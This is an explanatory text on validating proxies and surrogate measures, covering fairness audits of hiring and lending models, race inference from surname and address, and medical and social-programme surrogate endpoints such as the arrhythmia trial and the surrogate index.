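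An employer can check whether a score predicts performance equally well for each group by plotting job performance against the score, as the health-spending study did with illness. Measuring performance independently is difficult because managers may share the recruiters' preferences and give ratings that support the recruiters' mistakes. Sales, error rates or work samples graded without names are safer measures, though each covers only part of most jobs.

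To deal with selective labels, an employer can hire a few people at random from the applicants who meet the basic requirements but whom the model did not recommend. If they do as well as the recommended hires, the model's recommendations are useless. But twenty such hires would reveal only a large difference. If 80% of them succeed, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so an employer would need several rounds of hiring to tell mildly useful recommendations from useless ones.

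## Detecting stand-ins for race and sex

A model can still use race and sex after a developer deletes them from its inputs, because the remaining inputs may reveal both. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem redundant encoding and gives the example of a Facebook profile. If a gay user's sex and stated romantic interests were removed, a system with years of their online activity could almost certainly still infer that they are gay.

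### How harmless inputs reveal a removed characteristic

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language people speak at home is a much better clue to whether they are immigrants if one also knows which country they live in. Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers in France and 1,000 in Germany:

| | Speak French at home | Speak German at home |
|---|---|---|
| Live in France | 900, none of them immigrants | 100, all immigrants |
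| Live in Germany | 100, all immigrants | 900, none of them immigrants |

A customer's language and country can together identify every immigrant, even when either one alone leaves the chance that the customer is an immigrant at 10%, the same as for everyone else. An auditor who checks the inputs one at a time will then find nothing wrong.

Weak clues can also add up. Suppose a shop records 101 buying habits, each of which 60% of women and 40% of men have. A guess at a customer's sex from one habit is right 60% of the time. If the habits are independent within each sex, a guess from the majority of 11 habits is right 75% of the time, and a guess from the majority of all 101 is right 98% of the time. Real habits are correlated, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy, but many companies hold thousands of facts about each customer.

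The direct way to check for stand-ins is to train a second model to predict the removed characteristic from the inputs, using people for whom it is known. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) does this with police reports that prosecutors read when deciding whether to charge someone. Under California's rules for race-blind charging, the reports must not mention race, skin tone or names. After software removed these details, models were worse at predicting the arrested person's race, especially from reports that had contained strong clues. Their predictions were then about as accurate as the weak guess a prosecutor could make from the facts of the case.

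### Inputs that predict the target and inputs that only reveal race

If the second model guesses race well, the inputs could serve as a stand-in for race, but the original model may not be using them that way. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell disease uses it because the variant causes the disease. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, even if the correlation were strong. He contrasts such cases with Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, in which an input is useful to the decision-maker because it reveals the protected characteristic.

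A hypothetical employer used to hire 50% of applicants from Group 1 and 30% from Group 2, two groups of the same size. In Group 1, 80% of applicants listen to a certain radio station, compared with 20% in Group 2. Within each group, listening makes no difference to an applicant's chances. The employer still hired 46% of listeners and 34% of other applicants, because most listeners are in Group 1. A model trained on those decisions, with radio listening but not group membership as an input, will learn to score listeners higher.

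An analyst can detect this by looking within groups. If an input is useful only because it reveals G, then

E[S | input, G] = E[S | G]

where S is the label. A typing test would fail this condition if good typists did better at the job in both groups. The check needs a sound label, though. If recruiters also liked applicants who shared their taste in radio, the station would predict hiring within each group and look like a legitimate input.

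Many inputs are partly relevant to the outcome and partly stand-ins for race or sex. A postcode, for example, may predict loan repayment through local unemployment and also reveal race. Tschantz describes measuring how much such an input contributes to a disparity by replacing its value with the average for everyone and checking how far the correlation between predictions and race falls. This tests the existing model, without retraining. To find out whether the algorithm would find another stand-in, developers can retrain the model without the input. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination covers all of people's concerns.

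### Coston's test

Coston proposes a test of the finished score, which does not require access to the inputs. It addresses discriminant validity, or whether a score picks up something it shouldn't. A good score may still correlate with race if the target does. Coston therefore asks whether the score predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts a forbidden one. With one acceptable outcome, the procedure is:

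1. Choose an acceptable outcome, such as good grades, and a forbidden one, such as race. Both must be yes-or-no, and the analyst needs both for every person in the test data.
2. Set some people aside and use them to convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately. Coston fits a logistic curve for each outcome, a method called Platt scaling.
3. For everyone else, calculate the log loss on each outcome, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the converted score gave to what was actually true of the person.
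4. Subtract each person's loss on the acceptable outcome from their loss on the forbidden one.
5. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight but is not thrown off by a few extreme ones.

Suppose a student is a woman with good grades, and the converted scores give her a 60% chance of good grades and a 50% chance of being a woman. The model's losses for her are 0.51 and 0.69, so the difference is 0.18 in the model's favour. The model passes if the differences across all students would be unlikely for a model that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable one. The developer therefore has to produce enough evidence of discriminant validity for the model to pass.

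Often several outcomes are acceptable and none is clearly best. In that case the analyst ranks the losses for each person from lowest to highest. With three acceptable outcomes and one forbidden one, the forbidden outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the model predicted all four equally well. The analyst then shuffles the outcome labels within each person many times and counts how often the average rank is at least as high as the real one:

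p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with a rank at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

A model can pass a test based on average rank even if it predicts race better than one of the acceptable outcomes. For example, if it predicted every student's race more accurately than their bar-exam results, but less accurately than both measures of their grades, race would always rank third and the model would pass. It is safer to also run the single-outcome test against each acceptable outcome.

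### The law-school study

Coston applied the test to data on American law students. A simple model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. First-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam were the acceptable outcomes, and sex and race (White or not) were the forbidden ones.

The model passed the test for sex, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best-predicted for 2%. It failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

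Coston then tried adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess race from the first model's internal representation of each student, and the first model learns to make this difficult. The correlation between predictions and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, below the correlation with any acceptable outcome. An auditor who looked only at correlations would have declared the problem solved, but the new model did not pass either. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, helps to explain why:

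| Outcome | Original model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Sex | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The original model separated students by race far better than by the grades it was trained to predict. Adversarial training removed much of the model's information about race, but the model still separated students by race about as well as by anything else. It also became noticeably worse at predicting who would pass the bar.

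Without the calibration step, both models would have passed the test for race. About 93% of the students in the data were White, while raw predictions of above-median grades centre on 50%, so the raw score appears to predict race poorly even when it contains a lot of information about it.

But calibration doesn't fully remove the effect of unequal base rates. A model with no information about students' race can give every student a 93% chance of being White and have an average log loss of 0.25. For an outcome that half of students have, a model with no information has a loss of 0.69. Almost any score will therefore appear to predict a very common or very rare characteristic better than it predicts above-median grades. A result in Coston's appendix is probably an example: the model did not pass the test for high family income, which about 8% of applicants had, although its AUC for income was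 only 0.54.

The non-pass for race is convincing mainly because the AUC of 0.89, which doesn't depend on base rates, supports it. In other cases an analyst could divide each loss by the loss of a model with no information before comparing the losses. Other weaknesses of the law-school data are that some records were missing, particularly for non-White applicants, and that a student's grades depend partly on which school they attended.

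### The recidivism study

Coston also tested COMPAS, the reoffending score from Broward County. The acceptable outcome was rearrest within two years, and the forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The rearrest label has all the problems of arrest data, and Coston used it only to illustrate the method. Age is a legitimate input for such a score, but a court might want to know whether the score does more than identify young defendants.

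The score's AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. It clearly failed the test for age. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that Coston used to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% across two tests. But an appendix lists the race comparison as a pass, so that result is unresolved. Base rates may partly explain the result for age, since defendants under 25 were a minority. The data also have the selective labels problem, because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

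A model can fail to pass the test just because the sample was small. Suppose a model really predicts the acceptable outcome better, by an average of 0.03 in log loss, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. A standard t-test would need about 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Coston therefore recommends that when a model doesn't pass, its developers collect more data and then reconsider what the model is predicting. Adjusting the model repeatedly until it passes would make the p-value meaningless.

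A biased model can also pass the test, because the acceptable outcomes may themselves be biased. The St George's program's results matched the selection panel's decisions so closely that they would almost certainly have predicted those decisions better than they predicted applicants' sex. If the test had used the panel's decisions as the acceptable outcome, the program would have passed even though it marked women down.

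### Inferring race from surname and address

All these checks require knowing each person's race or sex, which many organisations don't know. US lenders generally can't ask about race when someone applies for a credit card or car loan. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of voting in Los Angeles, had to infer race because California, like most states, doesn't record it when people register to vote.

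The usual solution in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. Regulators used it in a case that led to a $98 million penalty against a car lender. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(G | surname, area) = P(G | surname) × P(area | G, surname) ÷ P(area | surname)

Nobody publishes the middle term for every surname, so BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has nothing to do with where they live. P(area | G, surname) then becomes P(area | G), which the census provides. The last term is the same for every group, so the analyst can ignore it, multiply the other two for each group, and divide each product by their sum:

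P(G | surname, area) = P(G | surname) × P(area | G) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

Take an imaginary surname whose holders are 60% White, 30% Black and 10% from other groups, and a neighbourhood where a larger share of the country's Black population lives than of its White population:

| Group | P(G given surname) | Residents per 100,000 members of the group | Product | Probability |
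|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Black | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Other | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is White, but the surname and address together suggest otherwise. The area figure must be the share of the group that lives in the area. Multiplying P(G | surname) by the group's share of the area's residents instead would count the national size of each group twice. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives an equivalent version that uses the group's share of the area's residents, but multiplies it by P(surname | G).

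The independence assumption is never exactly true, for example because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The Census Bureau's table covers only surnames shared by at least 100 people, which excludes many minority surnames. For people with rarer names, the method uses only the address.

### Checking inferred race against reported race

Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters report, so researchers often use their voter files to validate BISG. According to *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, BISG is right for about 85% of Florida voters. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They gave each person the likeliest label, and their counts yield these rates:

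| Group | Of people given this label, share who reported it | Of people who reported this group, share given the label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

Overall accuracy was 81%, but labelling all of these voters White would have been right 67% of the time. The method mislabelled about a third of Black voters as White. An auditor counting the Black customers a bank turned away needs the right-hand column, which vendors may not quote.

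These errors matter less if the analyst keeps each person's probabilities instead of assigning them a single race. The person in the example above would count as 0.69 of a Black resident and 0.23 of a White one. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) compared the two approaches on Florida's 2026 voter file. Assigning each voter the most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

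Self-reported race is the usual standard, but it may not be the cause of a disparity. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the race people identify with from the race others see them as. A recruiter who has seen only an application form reacts to the race the name suggests, so race inferred from the name could be closer to the cause of a disparity in the recruiter's decisions than self-reported race.

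### How the likeliest race can distort a disparity

Errors in inferred race can make a fair lender look unfair, or an unfair lender look fair, depending on which applicants are misclassified. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain this with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2, and the low-income one has 30 and 70. An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses will assign everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to Group 1 and everyone in the low-income one to Group 2.

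Suppose the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. The true approval rates are 70% for Group 1 and 30% for Group 2, a gap of 40 points. The auditor will count the 30 successful applicants from Group 2 in Group 1, and the 30 unsuccessful ones from Group 1 in Group 2, and so will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group:

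approval rate for group g = (sum of P(G = g) × A) ÷ (sum of P(G = g))

where A is 1 if the lender approved the loan and 0 if not, and each person's probability comes from their address. In this example, the weighted rates are 70% and 30%, which is correct. The method gives the wrong answer if the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently:

| Approval rates | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
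|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of high-income and 0% of low-income applicants, whatever their group | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group 1: 70% and 20%; Group 2: 80% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group 1: 80% and 30%; Group 2: 70% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The bottom row, which swaps the approval rates in Chen and colleagues' second example, is the most worrying for an audit. The lender favours Group 1 in both neighbourhoods, and weighting hides part of the gap because it gives neighbours the same probabilities whatever their group. In general, the error in a group's weighted rate is

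−(average covariance between membership of g and A, among people with the same address) ÷ P(G = g)

so the method is exact only if that average covariance is zero.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. Using addresses alone, they overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants when they assigned each applicant the most likely race, and understated them when they weighted applicants by the probability of each race. Auditors sometimes try to improve the first method by dropping people whose race is uncertain. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share dropped from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The people who remain tend to live in segregated areas, where incomes and approval rates also differ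 most.

Assigning each person their most likely race can also shrink the measured gap. Chasalow and colleagues prove that this always happens within a single area if, among people of the same race, the decision doesn't depend on surname. The gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of two error rates, one for each label, where the error rate is the share of people given that label who belong to the other group. If 25% of people labelled Black are White and 15% of those labelled White are Black, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 12.

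Both effects can occur in the same data. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to car-insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. By reported race, Black voters faced monthly premiums $2.66 higher on average than White voters. If mislabelling had only mixed the groups, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. The method was more likely to label people Black if they lived in heavily Black postcodes, where premiums differed for other reasons. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions reduced the gap to $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by inferred race. The prices were for a standard driver with a clean record, so race could affect them only through postcode, age and sex. This makes the study a severe test of an address-based method, and the distortion may be smaller where decisions depend less on location.

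### Better estimates when race is missing

Newer methods improve the probabilities, the way analysts use them, or both. In *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), adding first and middle names and using machine learning raised the AUC for identifying Black voters in Florida from 0.91 to about 0.95. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) relaxes the independence assumption by using voter files to find which surnames are common in which places.

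Chasalow and colleagues address countries and ethnic groups that have no table of surnames by race. They asked a language model for surnames typical of each group, then worked out what the names imply from where people with such names live. In Florida and North Carolina, the results were nearly as good as BISG's for White voters but worse for Black and Asian voters. Only 17% of voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian, because the list included names such as Lee, which most often belongs to White or Black voters in Florida.

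More accurate probabilities do not remove the bias that weighting causes when neighbours receive unequal treatment. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and address, but an audit is often meant to test whether it does. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a method called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname makes no difference among people of the same race in the same area. This is plausible for a lender whose software ignores names, but much less so for a recruiter who reads them.

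An analyst who trusts neither assumption can report a range from a sensitivity analysis, as with unknown arrest rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) does this for medical models, which are often tested for how many ill people they miss in each group. Suppose a model misses 200 of 1,000 ill patients. The average probability of belonging to Group 2 is 40% among the missed patients and 30% among the 800 others. The weighted estimate is therefore 80 missed out of 320 ill patients in Group 2, or 25%. If the probabilities are 5 points too low among the missed patients and 2 points too high among the others, the model actually misses 90 of 314, or 29%. Other plausible errors give the rest of the range.

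Knowing the reported race of even some of the people would narrow that range. An organisation could ask a random sample to volunteer their race, for use only in the audit, and measure the error in the inferred probabilities separately for people it approved and people it refused. Those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the organisation should also compare the two groups' addresses and the decisions it made about them. Where customers don't want the organisation to have this information, Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold it and run the comparison.

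## Testing whether a change in the proxy means a change in the target

A proxy can predict the target well in every group and still mislead an organisation that tries to change the proxy. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a US study of heart drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats and raised mortality

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the late 1980s, researchers had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, even among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths. Doctors were in effect using suppression as a surrogate endpoint, an early or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients.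 Here T is death and S is the frequency of extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking two of the drugs, encainide or flecainide, by April 1989.

The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to find out whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Only those patients entered the main comparison. They then received either a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

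In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

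The drugs did improve the proxy, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to them. Researchers who counted only extra beats would have judged the drugs a success. They might also have overlooked beta blockers, which, Maloney notes, improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several cases of the same pattern in other diseases. Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis made bones denser but increased fractures. Hormone replacement therapy improved women's blood fats after menopause but increased heart attacks.

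### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once S is known, T should no longer depend on the treatment A:

T ⊥ A | S

In other words, treated and untreated people with the same value of S should have the same chance of the outcome. Analysts often apply the condition among people who also share the same inputs X. If it holds, a treatment can change T only by changing S:

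E[T | A] = average of E[T | S] over the values of S that occur under A

People with fewer extra heartbeats may die less often, but extra beats are a reliable proxy for judging a drug only if reducing them also reduces deaths. Encainide and flecainide reduced extra beats but increased deaths, so the proxy failed this test.

A hypothetical treatment shows how this can happen. Among untreated patients, 12% of those with frequent extra heartbeats die, compared with 8% of the others. The treatment cuts the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 75% to 25%, which by itself would lower the overall risk of death by 2 percentage points. But it also raises everyone's risk by 3 points through another route, perhaps by occasionally triggering a more dangerous rhythm.

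| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 75% | 25% |
| Risk of death with frequent extra beats | 12% | 15% |
| Risk of death without them | 8% | 11% |
| Overall risk, as predicted from S | 11% | 9% |
| Actual overall risk | 11% | 12% |

An analyst who relies on S will expect the treatment to prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, but it will cause 10. The analyst can't detect this error from the correlation between S and T, because frequent extra beats go with a 4-point higher risk of death in both columns. To detect it, the analyst must compare treated and untreated patients with the same S, among whom the treated are 3 points more likely to die.

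That comparison needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin of error around the 3-point gap would be about 3.1 points, so the analyst would miss the gap about half the time. A surrogate may pass Prentice's test in a small trial only because few people died. Reliably detecting the overall 1-point increase in deaths would take about 16,000 patients per group, whereas 20 per group would be enough to show that the treatment suppresses extra beats. Researchers want surrogates because they allow much smaller trials, but those trials can be too small to detect an increase in deaths, so a harmful treatment can look good for years.

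The criterion can also fail when a treatment can affect the target only through the proxy. Suppose that half of all patients have badly scarred hearts and a 16% risk of death, while the rest have a 4% risk. Scarring causes the extra beats, but the beats themselves are harmless. A treatment stops the beats in half of the patients with scarred hearts and does nothing else. The overall risk stays at 10%, but an analyst who predicts it from S will expect 7%. Among patients without extra beats, 8% of the treated and 4% of the untreated will die, because the treated group includes people with scarred hearts.

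### Comparing effects across many trials

Prentice's criterion asks for a perfect surrogate, and a single trial can seldom show that one is perfect. In 2000 Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed using many trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on T. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, describe this approach as the gold standard for evaluating surrogates. It has three steps:

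1. In each past trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy, ΔS, and on the target, ΔT. Each is the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups.
2. Fit a line to the trials: ΔT = intercept + slope × ΔS + scatter.
3. Measure ΔS in a new trial and use the line to predict ΔT, with an interval that allows for the scatter.

Suppose past trials of one class of drugs give the line

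change in deaths per 1,000 patients = 2 − 1.5 × (fall in S)

and true effects scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4. If a new drug lowers S by 10 units, the prediction is 13 fewer deaths, with a 95% interval from 5 to 21 fewer. A drug that lowers S by only 4 units is predicted to prevent 4 deaths, but the interval runs from 12 fewer to 4 more. In this example S has to fall by about 6.6 units before the interval excludes harm. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. Real intervals are wider, because analysts also have to allow for uncertainty in the line and in the new drug's effect on S.

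A surrogate can do well here even if it fails Prentice's criterion. If every drug in a class raised the risk of death by the same 3 points through another route, the line's intercept would include that harm and the predictions would still be right. The predictions can be wrong for a new drug whose other effects differ from those of the drugs in past trials.

The fitting needs care because each trial estimates both effects from the same patients. If chance puts healthier people in the treated group, both S and T will look better there, so the points from small trials can slope upwards even if the true effects are unrelated. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues (2026) call ordinary unweighted regression unsuitable for this reason and recommend models that account for the errors in both effects and the correlation between those errors. They wrote their report, *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate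 Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

Each trial contributes one point to the line, so twenty trials with 50,000 patients give only twenty points. Stijven and Gilbert add that the method treats past trials as a random sample from a population of possible trials, and that its conclusions hold only for new trials from the same population. They apply it to antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, where the population is all the large vaccine trials that could have taken place in 2020 and 2021. A trial of a vaccine that works very differently would fall outside it. They concede that the idea of such a population is vague, but without one nobody can say which future trials the evidence covers.

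Evidence against a surrogate can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the arrhythmia trial's warning to heart conditions that the trial did not study.

### Correlation between patients and correlation between trials

Cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than those whose tumours do not. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* says that people often treat the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, as a valid surrogate for survival simply because of this pattern. But patients who respond may have been healthier to begin with, so the pattern doesn't establish that a drug with a higher response rate will extend more lives than one with a lower rate.

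*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviews the evidence for colorectal cancer. It reports trial-level R², the share of the variation between trials in treatment effects on survival that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. The median was 0.33 for response rate in cancer that had spread, and 0.55 for the time until the disease worsened or the patient died. The highest value was 0.92, for the time patients with earlier-stage colon cancer remained free of disease after treatment.

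Treatments that patients receive after their cancer progresses may partly explain the weaker results. Bujkiewicz and colleagues point out that a drug can delay progression without extending life if effective drugs are available afterwards. The surrogate could therefore become less reliable as later treatments improve, even if the first drug works the same way as before.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues rank evidence for surrogates in three levels. Applied to extra heartbeats before the arrhythmia trial, the levels would have shown what was missing:

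| Level | Evidence | Extra heartbeats before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised trials show that effects on S predict effects on T | None |
| 2 | People with better values of S have better outcomes | Patients with fewer extra beats were less likely to die |
| 3 | There is a plausible biological reason for the link | Extra beats might trigger a fatal rhythm |

They hold that a surrogate must be biologically plausible, but that plausibility alone is not enough. LDL cholesterol has support as a surrogate at every level of evidence, including statin trials in which larger falls in cholesterol predicted larger gains in survival.

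The distinction matters when researchers claim to have "validated" a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, compares two trial plans. One justified measuring artery stiffness by citing its correlation with heart disease, which is level 2 evidence. The other justified measuring blood pressure by citing a meta-analysis, which combined many trials and linked treatment effects on blood pressure to effects on heart disease and death.

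Agencies that decide which treatments health systems should pay for disagree about how strong a level 1 relationship must be. Germany's IQWiG sets a minimum correlation. Guidance written for Britain's NICE suggests that a minimum may be unnecessary and agencies should look at the predicted effect and its uncertainty. The British approach has an advantage, because even when the correlation is high, the interval around the predicted effect can include harm if a drug has a small effect on S.

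### How often accepted surrogates have strong support

The FDA relied on surrogates for about 60% of the new drugs it approved over two decades, according to Bujkiewicz and colleagues. The agency publishes a table of surrogates that companies may use. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for trial-level evidence behind 37 of them, all for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, they found no published meta-analysis that related effects on the surrogate to effects on any outcome that matters to patients. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*, reports that few of the other 15 had strong evidence.

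This is hard to reconcile with FDA officials' statement, reported in FAS's *Confirming Hope*, that ordinary approvals based on surrogates usually rest at least on meta-analyses of this kind. When a meta-analysis is missing, nobody has published the evidence needed to tell a good surrogate from a bad one like extra heartbeats. The surrogate may still be good, because the disease may have had too few trials for a meta-analysis.

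Surrogate endpoints have a similar record in cancer. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* reviewed 15 analyses that the FDA published between 2005 and 2022 and found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival in only one. The agency had chosen to study these surrogates, so a lack of data is a less convincing explanation for this result.

NICE has also often accepted weak evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 of its decisions on cancer treatments, which discussed 37 surrogates. Companies or reviewers supported 11 of these with randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion. The remaining 7 had no supporting evidence.

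Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring follow-up. The FDA's accelerated approval route allows a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and requires the company to run later trials to confirm it. But most adult cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025 were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. The quality of the surrogate matters more for those approvals because they don't depend on a later confirmatory trial.

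### The surrogate index

Social programmes have a similar problem. A government that wants to know whether job training raises employment over nine years can't wait nine years to decide whether to continue the programme. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose combining several early outcomes to predict the late one.

Their method uses two datasets. An experiment records the treatment A, the early outcomes S and people's earlier characteristics X, but ends before anyone can observe T. A second, observational dataset records S, X and T, but not who received the treatment. The analyst uses the second dataset to estimate the index, which is the expected long-term outcome for someone with given early outcomes and characteristics:

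index(S, X) = E[T | S, X]

The estimated effect on T is then the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and older records show that the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each maths point and 0.3 higher for each reading point. The estimated effect of smaller classes on finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

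The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same X, who gets the treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it | More motivated people choose the training |
| Surrogacy | Prentice's criterion, given X: T ⊥ A given S and X | Smaller classes improve social skills that the tests don't measure |
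| Comparability | People with the same S and X have the same expected T in both datasets | A good test score leads to a job in one region but not in another |

Random assignment guarantees the first assumption. The others are harder to defend. Nobody in either dataset has a record of both A and T, so the two datasets provide no way to check them.

Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that judges advertisements by clicks. In its past data, people who clicked on informative advertisements often went on to buy something. If the shop then tries a misleading headline, clicks will rise and the index will predict sales that never come. Adding the time people spend on the website reduces the error, since people whom the headline misled will probably leave quickly. (The next section deals with proxies that fail because people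 are under pressure to improve them.)

An analyst who doubts surrogacy can still report a range. If the treatment's effect through other routes is at most c for people with any given S and X, the true effect is within c of the estimate. In the heartbeat example, the estimate was 2 points fewer deaths, and the other route added 3 points. Setting c to 3 gives a range from 5 points fewer deaths to 1 point more, which includes the actual harm. The analyst still needs outside evidence to justify the value of c.

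### Nine years of job-training results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme called GAIN, which helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in the late 1980s followed participants for 36 quarters (nine years), so the researchers could compare the index's predictions with the actual results. They treated Riverside County, with 5,445 participants, as the experiment and left out its long-term results. They used Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with 13,725 participants, as the observational data and left out who had received the programme.

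| Estimate for Riverside | Effect on employment rate | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect over nine years | 6.4 points | $249 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters | 11.7 points | $327 |
| Index based on one quarter | 1.1 points | $42 |
| Index based on three quarters | 4.2 points | $155 |
| Index based on six quarters | 6.1 points | $239 |

The effect on employment faded over time, so an evaluator who assumed that the first six quarters were typical would have estimated almost twice the actual effect over nine years. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the actual effect because it used data from the other counties on how early employment relates to employment over the whole nine years.

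The researchers could also test the assumptions, because they had the data they had hidden from the method. With early outcomes from only one quarter, surrogacy clearly failed. People in the programme had employment rates 5.2 percentage points higher than other people with the same early outcomes and characteristics. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

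Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had long-term employment rates 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a difference that is the same for everyone in Riverside cancels out when the analyst subtracts the untreated group from the treated group. A failure of comparability biases the estimate more when early success leads to long-term success more often in one place than in another. Without the comparability assumption, the data are consistent with any effect from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. Without the surrogacy assumption, the range is from a fall of 18.6 to a rise of 12.4.

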